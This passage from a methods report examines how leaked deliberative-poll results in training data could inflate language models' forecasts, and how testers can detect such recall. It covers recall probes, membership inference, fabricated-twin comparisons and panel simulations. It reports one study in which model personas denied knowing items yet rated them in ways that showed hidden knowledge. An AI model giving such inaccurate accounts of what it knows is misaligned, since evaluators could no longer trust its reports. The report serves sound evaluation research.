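The value of m is hard to guess, but researchers have measured something close to it by planting test questions in training data. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Some questions appeared with their answers 4, 12, 36 or 144 times in the language models' training text, while 10,000 others never appeared. The largest model trained from scratch, with 1.6 billion parameters (weights), correctly answered 52 per cent of the unseen questions, 68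 per cent of those it had seen four times and 82 per cent of those it had seen twelve times.

If every planted question counts as leaked and recall is always correct, the formula implies that m was about 0.32 after four copies and 0.63 after twelve. For a model with 124 million parameters, four copies give an m of only about 0.10. Retention from a given number of copies rises with model size and falls with the amount of training text.

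Multiple-choice questions only require a model to choose among a few options. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how leaked test data affects accuracy when a model has to write out its answer. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a collection of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to about ten copies, accuracy stayed near that of a model trained without the test set, but it jumped at around 100 copies.

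The gain came entirely from memorisation, because accuracy fell to nearly zero, the same level as the clean models, when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. With 316 copies in the training data, making the model choose its words more randomly cut accuracy by about 45 per cent on short solutions, but by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of about 400 tokens (words or fragments of words). A deliberation result such as "64 per cent" takes up only a few tokens, so more random word choice may do little to stop a model from recalling it.

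Models also forget leaked data as training continues. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of several benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, and accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of that gain had disappeared. A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect grew with the number of copies and then faded, but with 144 copies it was still statistically significant at the end of training. The effect was also significant with the fewest copies, but not with the numbers in between, which suggests that chance plays a large part in these small differences.

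Fine-tuning may bring back a leaked result that a model seems to have forgotten. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes models that had seen a test set five times. They lost their lead over clean models with more training, then regained it when fine-tuned on similar tasks. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on related problems overwrote some of what models had memorised from more than ten copies of a test set. Since developers fine-tune nearly every model they release as a chatbot, a tester can't assume that early exposure no longer affects accuracy.

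The effect of leaked questions also depends on when they appear in training. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, questions spread evenly through training had the largest effect on the model, larger than questions concentrated near the end. A famous deliberation is likely to appear throughout the training data, because journalists and academics keep mentioning it for years.

### Leakage can spread to other questions

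The formula assumes that a leaked outcome helps only with its own question. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with reworded benchmark questions that kept the original logic but little of the wording. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. They estimated that such rewordings naturally make up 4 in 10,000 training items. At that rate, accuracy on the untouched half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this was a weak check because the model scored close to chance on it.

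Similarly, a model trained on the results for 30 of the 47 proposals at America in One Room, a deliberative poll, might do better on the other 17 because it has learned how that panel tended to move. Suppose this raises its accuracy on questions it hasn't memorized from 0.60 to 0.65. If c·m is still 0.4, its overall score rises from 0.76 to 0.79. A tester who assumed the leak didn't affect the questions the model hadn't memorized would overestimate its skill by five percentage points. Holding back a whole deliberation is therefore safer than holding back only some of its questions.

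### Removing suspect questions can mislead too

In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) chose 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly, trained it on 300 of them and kept the other 300 for comparison. They did this with four models and two benchmarks. The models still got some of the questions they had been trained on wrong. The researchers suggest this is because a model learns to continue the text in training but has to choose between options in the test.

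They then used the best detection method from that experiment on existing models and MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. On the questions the method flagged as leaked, accuracy ranged from 39 per cent for DeepSeek-7B to 96 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The method makes mistakes, so these figures estimate recall only roughly, but they show that exposure can be common while its effect varies widely.

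Hidayat and colleagues also removed flagged questions and scored the models again. Under their "strong" definition, a question counted as leaked only if a model was flagged on it and answered it correctly. They removed 6,547 of 14,042 questions under this definition, and accuracy fell. When they removed flagged questions whether or not the answers were right, accuracy rose.

Accuracy falls under the strong definition partly because that definition removes only questions the model got right. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right, including 28 of the 40 flagged ones. It scores 70 per cent on both flagged and unflagged questions, so leakage has not helped it. Dropping only the 28 flagged questions it got right lowers its score to 42 out of 72, or 58 per cent, while dropping all 40 flagged questions leaves 42 out of 60, which is still 70 per cent. Testers should choose which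 questions to exclude based on publication history or recall probes, never on whether the model answered correctly.

### Where opinion data differ

These experiments show how recall behaves, but their numbers don't apply directly to deliberations. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't reason its way to the exact percentage for a particular panel. A rough memory of the answer is useless for a mathematics problem, but remembering only that support fell is enough to get the direction of a shift right.

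The planted items put the question and answer together in the same form as the test, whereas news reports paraphrase the question, round the figures and often leave out the starting opinion. Nobody knows how many times a given result appears in a commercial model's training data, so we can't tell which value of m applies. Today's leading models are also far larger than the ones in these experiments and train on far more text, two differences with opposite effects on how much a leaked result raises accuracy.

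Deliberations also offer far fewer questions. Bordt and colleagues could detect differences of a few points because they had thousands of questions. With 47 questions and an accuracy of 60 per cent, the standard error is about 7 points, so the 16-point rise in the first example would be a little over two standard errors. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same people answered all 47 questions and their answers are related. To measure the effect of leakage directly, a tester would have to compare predictions for published and unpublished outcomes across many deliberations.

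## Testing whether a model knows an outcome

To find out whether a model has memorized a result that could have been in its training data, a tester has to examine the model or that data. The table lists the main methods, roughly from the least to the most resource-intensive. Recall probes are the methods that prompt the model to reproduce a published result.

| Test | What goes in | What counts as a hit | How it misleads |
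|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Name and date of the deliberation | The model states the result | It may decline despite knowing, or guess well |
| Exact figure or next row | Part of a published sentence or table | The model supplies the missing figure | Short or predictable figures are easy to guess |
| Multiple choice | The true figure among altered ones | The model picks the true one unusually often | Position and plausibility can give it away |
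| Membership inference | The text of a report | The model finds the text unusually predictable | It often does no better than chance |
| Search of training data | Phrases and figures from the result | A document containing the result turns up | It misses paraphrases and needs a fully open model |
| Fabricated twin | A real item and an invented look-alike | Answers to the two differ systematically | The twin may differ in ways that matter |

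### Asking for the result

The simplest test is to name the deliberation and ask the model what happened, for example how the Irish assembly voted on its second ballot. If the model answers "50 to 39", the result was almost certainly in its training data, but the tester learns very little from an answer of "I don't know".

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked three models for the published results of six questions from four surveys. Each prompt named the survey and question and allowed the answer "unknown". The models declined all 180 requests. When Doudkin removed the "unknown" option and demanded a best recollection, two of the models gave figures. Their average errors were 7.11 and 7.27 percentage points, compared with 7.65 and 8.84 when a neutral prompt asked them to estimate the same results. Doudkin concludes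 that the models may have been adjusting half-remembered figures, though the change of wording might have helped for some other reason. A tester should run both the recall prompt and the neutral prompt and compare the errors.

Models also misremember outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested recall of 100 events from the prediction market Kalshi that predated each model's training cutoff. Recall was most reliable for entertainment, and was low and often wrong for politics. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false memories accounted for more of the disagreement between models' forecasts and market prices than missing memories did. The tester should record wrong answers separately from refusals, because false memories can lower a model's score.

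A tester can also ask only whether support rose or fell, like the direction-only question in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). This can detect a rough memory of the result, but a model that forecasts well can give the same answers. Random guessing would get 15 or more of 20 directions right only 2 per cent of the time, but a model that forecasts directions with 60 per cent accuracy would do so about one time in eight, without remembering any results.

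### Exact percentages and the next row of a table

Exact figures are harder to forecast. A model that could narrow each final percentage to 21 equally likely whole numbers would guess the exact figure correctly about 5 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting three or more exact figures right in ten independent questions would be about 1 per cent. A tester can ask the model for the figure, or blank it out in a sentence from the press release and ask the model to fill the gap.

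Gap-filling needs a comparison with texts the model can't have read. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, masked the proper names in passages from scientific papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 46 per cent of them in papers from 2020, which its training data probably included, and 36 per cent in papers published after its cutoff. The first figure alone is therefore not strong evidence that the model remembered the papers.

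*Elephants Never Forget* (2024) describes several tests for tables. In one, the model is given consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to produce the next row word for word. In another, it is given a single row with one highly distinctive value removed and has to supply that value. An earlier 2024 paper with the same main title reports that GPT-3.5 completed 35 of 136 rows of Iris, a widely copied dataset of flower measurements, and GPT-4 completed 125.

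The individual answers from America in One Room are far less widely known than the headline results, so a model that can't continue the file of answers may still have learned those results. Most of the policy answers are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a model could predict many of them from the respondent's other answers. The tester should check how often an ordinary statistical model, fitted to other rows, gets the same values right.

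Even word-for-word reproduction can be a coincidence if the text is short. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model OLMo 2 32B, given the start of a Wikipedia passage, would produce the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5 per cent of passages from its training data, and about a quarter as often for comparable passages outside that data. So roughly 24 per cent of the exact matches were not evidence of memorisation. A result such as "64 per cent" is shorter than ten tokens, so a model could also reproduce it by coincidence.

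Cooper and colleagues propose running the same probe on matched controls, meaning texts of the same kind that the model can't have seen. Each item gets a score, which for a deliberation could be the share of 100 repeated answers that give the exact published figure. The p-value for the item is then:

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

Here *N* is the number of controls and *k* is the number that score at least as high as the item. With 19 unpublished results as controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which requires the published result to outscore all 19. The controls must resemble the published results in format, topic and difficulty, or the comparison may detect those differences instead. Cooper and colleagues also stress that failing the test is not evidence that the model never saw the text, since a model can retain information that a particular prompt doesn't bring out.

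### Multiple choice and the chance rate

A multiple-choice probe shows the published figure with three altered ones and asks which is real. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right, or five out of 20 on average. The binomial distribution gives the chance of doing better by luck:

| Correct answers out of 20 | Chance if the model guesses |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 10.2% |
| 9 or more | 4.1% |
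| 10 or more | 1.4% |
| 11 or more | 0.4% |

On 20 questions with four options each, a model needs nine right answers before guessing becomes an implausible explanation by the usual 5 per cent standard. A model that scores lower may still know some of the outcomes. One that remembers a fifth of them and guesses the rest would average eight right, and would reach nine only about 40 per cent of the time. With 100 questions the threshold is 33, and the same model would reach it about 94 per cent of the time.

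These calculations assume that a model with no memory of the results is equally likely to pick each option, but in practice an option's position strongly affects how likely a model is to pick it. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), which introduced a test of this kind, recommends placing the original text in positions that the model doesn't favour. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, found that GPT-6 Luna chose the first option in 97 per cent of queries. They showed each question four times, with the original in a different position each time, and averaged the probabilities.

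The altered options can also look less natural than the original. Wongso and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to pick published descriptions of places out of sets that included three slightly altered copies. It favoured the original in 47.2 per cent of cases, and it favoured the unaltered version exactly as often in a control quiz made from descriptions that had never been published. If a deliberation quiz had the same flaw, a model with no memory of the results would get nine or more of 20 right about two times in three, so the tester would have to require 14 correct answers instead of nine. Janicki and colleagues found a similar pattern with sets of one genuine passage and three paraphrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the genuine passage for 92 per cent of the older papers and 82 per cent of those published after its training cutoff.

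If percentage options give away the answer, it is probably because the true figure is the most plausible. If the options are 12, 38, 64 and 95, a model that knows something about Irish opinion can pick 64 without having read the result. Options of 62, 63, 64 and 65 make this much harder, but they also fail to detect a model that remembers only "about two thirds". A tester could run both versions, and should make the true figure the lowest, second lowest, second highest and highest option equally often, so that a habit of choosing middle values doesn't help.

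Hidayat and colleagues deliberately trained models on 300 of 600 exam questions, then checked how well several probes identified the leaked ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged questions that had leaked with the share of leaked questions that the probe flagged. Their preferred method was to have the model write out the answer options and to compare these with the originals. It scored between 82 and 100. Another probe, which cut each question down to its last seven words and checked whether the model still answered correctly, scored only 51 to 71. Flagging every question would have scored 67, since half of them had leaked.

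Those models had been trained on the leaked questions ten times, so real leaks are probably harder to detect. A model that can write out a deliberation's questionnaire may have learned it from the briefing material, which contains no results.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Many methods use the probability that the model gives to each token. Min-K%, for example, uses the least likely tokens in a text, on the theory that a training text contains few tokens with very low probability. Researchers evaluate these methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

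Janicki and colleagues compared four methods that need only a model's written answers, using six models and passages from papers and Wikipedia. They had to assume that the older passages were in the training data. The methods' AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.57. Newer models tended to recognise more of the older texts, but they also appeared to recognise more texts from after their cutoffs.

The signal is stronger for whole collections of texts. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) had models predict selected tokens in a document, once with the document alone and once after extracts from similar documents in the same collection. The extracts tended to improve predictions when the collection was new to the model and worsen them when the model had memorised it. With 100 documents per collection, this method achieved an average AUC of 0.95 on 11 open models whose training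 data is known, compared with 0.60 for Min-K%. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that differences in date or subject may explain part of the gap, because the unseen collections were newer than the training data.

The method did not work on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as chat assistants instead of continuing the text. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6, collections that were probably in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. Many providers also restrict access to token probabilities, which rules out methods like Min-K%.

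A single deliberation rarely produces 100 similar documents, so a tester usually has to rely on the weak signal from individual texts. Even a reliable result might show only that a model had trained on the final report, not that it had memorized a particular vote. A model that had not trained on the report could also have learned the vote from a newspaper.

### Searching the training data

If a model is fully open, meaning its developer publishes the training data, the tester can search that data for the result. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of search on a large scale with OLMo-2 in *Critical Confabulation*. They wanted to test whether language models could plausibly fill gaps in historical records, so they needed documents that the model had not read. They searched all of OLMo-2's published training data for every sentence in 20,686 documents from an archive of Black writing.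 They classed a document as seen if its sentences produced at least 100 matches, and 21 per cent of the documents met that threshold.

To check these labels, they had OLMo-2 continue 500 "seen" and 500 "unseen" documents and compared its text with the originals. Average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.301 for the seen documents and 0.278 for the unseen ones. The difference is small, but it held up across several statistical tests. They also searched the training data for the names of people in the unseen documents, and treated a name as unknown to the model if it appeared fewer than 100 times.

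A threshold of 100 is far too high for deliberation results, because one sentence can reveal the result of a vote. The tester should search for the event's name together with each likely form of the result, such as "64%", "64 per cent" and "two thirds", and read every match. The search should also cover data from later training stages. It can still miss translations, unusual paraphrases and tables that software has broken up.

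If a careful search of a model's training data doesn't find a result, that is probably the best available evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, but the evidence applies only to that model. If the search finds the result, other developers who collected text from the same websites may well have it too. A match doesn't show that the model can recall the result, so the tester also needs a recall probe.

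### Real items and fabricated twins

A model's knowledge can also affect its answers without the model stating it. In mathematics, testers can look for this by changing the numbers in a problem and calculating the new answer. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviews this kind of comparison. Testers can't do the same with a deliberation result, because an opinion has no correct answer and nobody can calculate how a panel would have voted on an altered proposal.

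*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for hidden knowledge in opinion ratings. The test pairs obscure but real food supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations with invented twins. Each twin has a similar-looking name that suggests the same kind of thing. For example, the supplement psyllium husk is paired with "Psyllyer humb". A persona agent that knows nothing about either item should, on average, rate them the same.

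They generated 1,158 candidate twins and discarded 697 because at least one of the models in the study answered that it recognised them. The final set had 178 pairs, 88 in which the documented facts about the real item were favourable and 90 in which they were unfavourable. Five model endpoints (specific models accessed through a provider's API) rated the items on scales from 1 to 7. Two were from Google's Gemini family and three from OpenAI's GPT family. The prompt told the models to answer as a person with little knowledge of the subject, and in the main condition it added that the person had never heard of the item.

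In a separate check, Lee and colleagues asked such personas whether they knew 24 of the real items. They asked 96 times at each of two endpoints, and no persona claimed to know one. But in the main experiment, the personas rated favourable real items 0.32 points higher than their twins (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across the five endpoints, and 72 of the 88 real items scored above their twins. In two other conditions, the prompt did not say that the item was unknown, and the researchers used only ratings from personas that denied knowing it. The difference was 0.39 when they asked about familiarity before the rating and 0.47 when they asked afterwards.

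For unfavourable items, two opposite effects largely cancelled out, leaving an average difference of only 0.08 (interval −0.06 to 0.20), which on its own would suggest no leak. For household chemicals and food additives, where the questions asked fairly directly about a documented hazard, the real items scored 0.36 points below their twins (−0.61 to −0.13). For brands and civic organisations, where the questions were less direct, such as how likely the person was to buy from a company, the real items scored 0.44 points above their twins (0.29 to 0.60).

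One possible explanation is that a real name seems familiar, which raises its rating, while what the model knows about the item can raise or lower it. Lee and colleagues separate the two with a simple calculation, where *d*₊ is the real-minus-twin difference for favourable items and *d*₋ is the same difference for unfavourable ones:

familiarity = (*d*₊ + *d*₋) / 2

content = (*d*₊ − *d*₋) / 2

For household chemicals, *d*₊ is 0.285 and *d*₋ is −0.565, which gives −0.14 for familiarity and 0.43 for content. For brands, the values are 0.505 and 0.631, which gives 0.57 for familiarity and −0.06 for content. The calculation assumes that familiarity affects both kinds of item equally, and that good and bad facts have equal and opposite effects.

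Lee and colleagues list several other limitations:

- They grouped the domains after seeing the overall result. The items and the wording of the questions also differed between domains, so the study can't show what caused the reversal.
- They had no comparison with people who really didn't know the items, so the study doesn't show how far the ratings are from human ones.
- The models that screened the twins were the same ones they tested, and each real item had only one twin.
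- Some of the difference may come from the names themselves. Without a persona, models rated the twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than the twins of unfavourable ones, so the invented names may still have carried hints about quality.

The effect is also modest. Personas described as experts and allowed to use their knowledge rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. Even so, the study gives testers good reason not to treat a model's denial of knowledge as proof that it doesn't know the outcome. The personas that denied knowledge had been told to be ignorant, so they may just have been following instructions. The same could happen with persona agents told that they have not heard how a deliberation ended.

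### Building a twin for a deliberation question

The method could be adapted to deliberations, although none of these studies has tried it. At America in One Room, for example, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 43 to 13 per cent. The twin could be an invented panel of the same size and format, discussing an invented proposal of similar cost, such as a government savings account for every child who starts school. The tester would describe both panels to the model, with the same starting support of 43 per cent and equally detailed arguments, and ask it to predict the final support in each.

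Suppose the model predicts 20 per cent for the real proposal and 35 per cent for the twin. The real prediction is 15 points further in the direction of the published result, which might indicate recall. One pair is weak evidence, so the tester would repeat this for many proposals and average the differences, counting each as positive when the real prediction is further towards the published result than the twin's.

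The difficulty is that a good forecaster should pay attention to what a proposal says. Changing a supplement's name removes nothing that someone unfamiliar with it could use to judge it, but changing a proposal can change its merits. A savings account for schoolchildren might be more popular than a bond for newborns on its merits, so the model could predict different results through sound reasoning. Keeping the proposal and inventing only the panel avoids this problem, but the model may still recognise the proposal and recall the real result.

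To reduce the mismatch, the tester could write several twins for each proposal, ask people who don't know the real result which version would lose more support, and drop the pairs where they clearly pick one version. The tester could also run the same pairs on an open model whose weights were published before the event. Its training data can't include the outcome, so any average difference in its predictions must come from the pairs themselves. However, the older model may be a weaker forecaster than the model under test, so its predictions could fail to reflect differences between the proposals that would affect the newer model's predictions.

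## Checking whether known outcomes change the predictions

A model can have learned how a deliberation ended without using that information in its predictions. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 30 classic social experiments in two ways. They asked each model directly which way an intervention would push the outcome, and they had it play the participants and added up the participants' actions. Every model did better on the direct questions. The best model's net score for getting the direction right was 0.847 on the direct questions and 0.453 in the simulations.

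They give an invented example of how this can happen. Suppose an intervention raises the share of people who think cooperation benefits them from 25% to 75%. If those people cooperate and the rest don't, cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. A model trained to be helpful may accurately represent what people believe in each condition and still make every agent cooperate in both, so the simulated effect is zero.

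Models can also use knowledge that they should leave out of an answer. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes models that reveal information their character could not have, even when the prompt states the limits of the character's knowledge. That information was in the prompt, where it is probably easier to use than something the model read in training. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which has agents repeat published experiments on people, is closer to the problem here. Paraphrasing or anonymising the studies changed scores by at most 5.2 points, and recognising a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to reproduce its result.

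Three studies that compare models with real deliberative polls offer some evidence on whether knowing the outcome changes a model's predictions. Other work uses deliberation data for different purposes. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), for example, built personas from answers that citizens' assembly members gave before deliberating, to check whether the prompt was making simulated discussions too uniform.

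### Simulating the Shin-Kori panel

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Before panel members received any information, 57.0 per cent of those who chose a side favoured resuming. This share was 59.3 per cent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session. The main change was that the share of undecided members fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent.

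Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce these figures with six models. For each model they built 498 agents from the records of respondents to the first survey, sampled to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. An agent's prompt gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read two short summaries of the arguments, answered again, and debated for three rounds in groups of six.

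All six models ended with a majority for halting construction. Their final shares for resuming ranged from 30.6 to 49.1 per cent, missing the panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points. Predicting no change from the panel's first answer would have missed by 2.2 points. The agents' answers reflected some knowledge of Korean politics. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points at the start, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. But their figures for individual groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

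Jang and colleagues also asked each of the six models ten times, without a persona, which side the panel in the real deliberation had recommended and in what proportion. They report that all six correctly named resumption, but they don't say whether any gave the right proportion. A direct forecast from any of these models would therefore have been for the right side, even though the persona agents got it wrong.

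To find out whether this knowledge affected the simulation, Jang and colleagues repeated it with a fictional plant, "Garam units 1 and 2". No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's final figure. The gap grew for three models, from 15.0 to 21.9 points for GPT-6-sol, from 14.2 to 40.5 for GPT-6-luna and from 22.3 to 38.9 for Claude-Haiku-5.5. They conclude that knowing the real outcome does not explain the mismatch between the agents and the panel.

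### A second reading of the fictional-name test

That conclusion is well supported. If knowledge of the outcome had somehow pushed the agents towards the wrong answer, hiding the name should have brought them closer to the panel. But a tester worried about leakage has a different question, which is whether the agents would have done even worse without the knowledge. Agreement that falls when the name is hidden is what leakage would produce. Jang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and the comparison below is a reanalysis of their published figures. It shows the percentage of agents for resuming, first with the real name and then with the fictional one:

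| | First survey | After the summaries | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 → 42.8 | 41.0 → 34.5 | 44.2 → 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 → 43.2 | 63.3 → 29.3 | 45.0 → 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 → 27.7 | 38.6 → 27.1 | 49.1 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 → 14.5 | 34.0 → 28.9 | 30.6 → 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 → 34.1 | 34.7 → 16.7 | 36.9 → 20.3 |
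| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 → 90.4 | 61.4 → 65.5 | 43.0 → 43.2 |

With the fictional name, all six models were further from the panel in the first survey and after the summaries. The average gap grew from 17 to 26 points in the first survey, from 16 to 28 after the summaries, and from 18 to 26 after the debate.

Some of these differences could be noise, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Jang and colleagues ran three versions of the study with the real name, which were identical until the discussion began. At the first two stages, no model's share varied by more than 5 points between these runs. In the first survey, changing the name moved the shares of GPT-6-sol and Qwen-3.8-flash by less than 5 points, so those differences may be noise. The other four models dropped by 14 to 26 points. After the summaries, the drops for GPT-6-luna, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-Haiku-5.5 were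 still far larger than the noise, and GPT-6-sol's was slightly larger. The changes for the other two models were about the same size as the noise.

A tester should look at the direction of the change as well as the size of the error. In the first survey, GPT-6-luna's prediction of support for resuming was 12.5 points above the panel's with the real name and 13.8 points below it without the name. The size of the error barely changed, but the real name had raised predicted support by 26 points, towards the side that won.

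The final stage has no repeat run of the same debate to measure noise. The 95 per cent intervals for the real and fictional names are clearly separate for GPT-6-luna and Claude-Haiku-5.5, but they overlap for GPT-6-sol. The remaining three models reached almost the same final result under both names. This is some evidence against leakage, since news stories would have repeated the final recommendation more than any other result. The debate may also have masked any effect the name had at the start.

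The name could have raised support for legitimate reasons too. "Units 5 and 6" suggests an addition to an existing site, while "units 1 and 2" sounds like a new one. The agents also took the first survey before reading that construction was 28.8 per cent complete and had already cost 1.6 trillion won. If the lack of these facts was the main reason for the drop, it should have shrunk once the summaries supplied them. It shrank from 14 to 5 points for DeepSeek-V4.1 but grew from 26 to 34 for GPT-6-luna, and the average hardly changed. Still, a model may have learned much more about Shin-Kori than two short summaries contain, including how Koreans felt about it before the panel met, which a forecaster can fairly use.

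Models may also have recognised the real dispute despite the fictional name, because the summaries still mentioned the 2016 earthquake in Gyeongju, the Yangsan fault and the exact costs. Jang and colleagues don't report checking for this. If some models did recognise the dispute, the test would underestimate the effect of leakage. The second reading therefore remains possible but unproven. To settle it, a tester would need to measure how much the same models' predictions change when the name of a case with an unknown outcome is hidden.

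In another experiment, Jang and colleagues used the prompt to tell each agent which side its real respondent had taken at the start, and the final shares moved closer to the panel's in all six models. Many agents had disagreed with that side after reading the summaries, but 88 to 100 per cent of them ended up on it. Knowledge from training seems to have influenced the agents much less than a single line in the prompt did.

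### Wrong shifts despite public results

Wali and Tayyab had persona agents answer questions before and after reading the America in One Room briefing. They also tested models that could have learned the real results. Only GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions. The other four models answered 20, and three of them used only 100 personas.

The table gives the average shift on the five statements about supporters of the other party:

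| | Personas | Average shift | Wali and Tayyab's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | – | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 | Almost no change |

Coding the one charitable statement in the same direction as the others reduces Gemini's overshoot, but GPT-5.1's agents still became more hostile on all four hostile statements. These results don't look like a model reproducing an outcome it has memorised.

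GPT-5.1 did much better on policy. Its agents moved in the wrong direction on only 12 of the 47 proposals, but on four of the five statements about the other party. Wali and Tayyab suggest that a model can answer policy questions by retrieving known positions, but has to rely on stereotypes to simulate how people's feelings about opponents change. Leakage is another possible explanation, since the 2019 press release covered only policy. Or the briefing may have been more useful for the policy questions, since it consisted of policy arguments. Wali and Tayyab don't report a recall probe or a version with the event disguised, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

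One of their controls, which would be useful in any test of this kind, replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects such as pasta, chess and gardening. With these articles, the shift on the five statements became −0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. GPT-5.1's agents therefore moved in the same direction as the participants after reading the unrelated articles, but in the opposite direction after reading the arguments in the briefing. A shift in the right direction is weak evidence that a model has weighed the arguments unless the shift disappears when the arguments are removed.

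The diagnostic also compares agents with people who were treated differently. In the main test, the agents read the briefing but, unlike the human participants, couldn't discuss it or question experts. When Wali and Tayyab also showed agents comments from other agents, GPT-5.1's average shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot grew.

Both studies switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-5.1 had to reply with only a number. A model that can reason before it answers has more chance to recall a result and use it. These agents did not use public results, but that is weak evidence about models that reason or models that forecast a panel's figures directly.

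### People who moved in the same direction as the polls

DeliberationBench instead measures whether conversations with a chatbot move real people in the direction that deliberation moved a panel. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The topics covered 65 proposals from four deliberative polls. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. All rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

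The discussions lasted ten minutes on average. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots from Meta's Community Forum. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll, and the two were positively associated for both America in One Room (p = 0.02) and the Meta forum (p = 0.01). Among people who had talked about travel, they found no evidence of an association (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

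The results did not match on polarisation. Deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, but talking to a chatbot left it almost unchanged (+0.03 points). The spread of opinion also increased slightly after the conversations, whereas it had decreased in the original polls. The six models had similar effects on people.

A model trained on the poll results could produce the association without reasoning well about the issues. For example, the proposal to give every newborn a government bond lost most of its support at America in One Room. A model trained on this result might treat the proposal as one that people reject on reflection, so it might raise the cost early and spend less time on the benefits. It could also tell the user how the panel had voted. Either way, the user would probably move in the panel's direction.

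A model that had never seen the result could have the same effect by presenting the arguments that persuaded the panel. Those arguments appear in the briefing materials and in years of public debate. The travel group doesn't help separate the two explanations, because poll results are irrelevant to a conversation about holidays. The similarity between the models doesn't help either, since they probably share much of their training data, including both the arguments and the results.

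Neither the paper nor its supplement addresses this kind of leakage. When the supplement mentions "contamination", it means participants' attitudes to particular AI companies and travel-group conversations straying into policy. To prevent such contamination, the researchers told the models not to reveal their name or maker, and told the models in the travel group to discuss only travel.

How much leakage matters depends on the claim. DeliberationBench is meant to show whether a model's influence is benign, and a model that moves people with fair arguments may be a benign influence even if it has read the poll. The same researchers acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) that a model could move people in the right direction "for the wrong reasons", such as faulty or one-sided arguments. Leakage matters more if the results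 are used to infer that the models would also move people as deliberation would on an issue that no panel has considered.

A tester with the transcripts could search them for references to the polls and check whether the association is stronger for the proposals whose results received the most publicity. A tester could also repeat the conversations about the Meta forum's proposals with an open model released before the forum's results, though an older model may argue less well.

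Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to replace some of the human participants with simulated users, so that they can test every new model cheaply. If the model simulating a user was trained on the poll's results, its answers could shift toward the panel's whatever the chatbot says, so the tester would need to check both models for leakage.

### Why hiding a name can mislead

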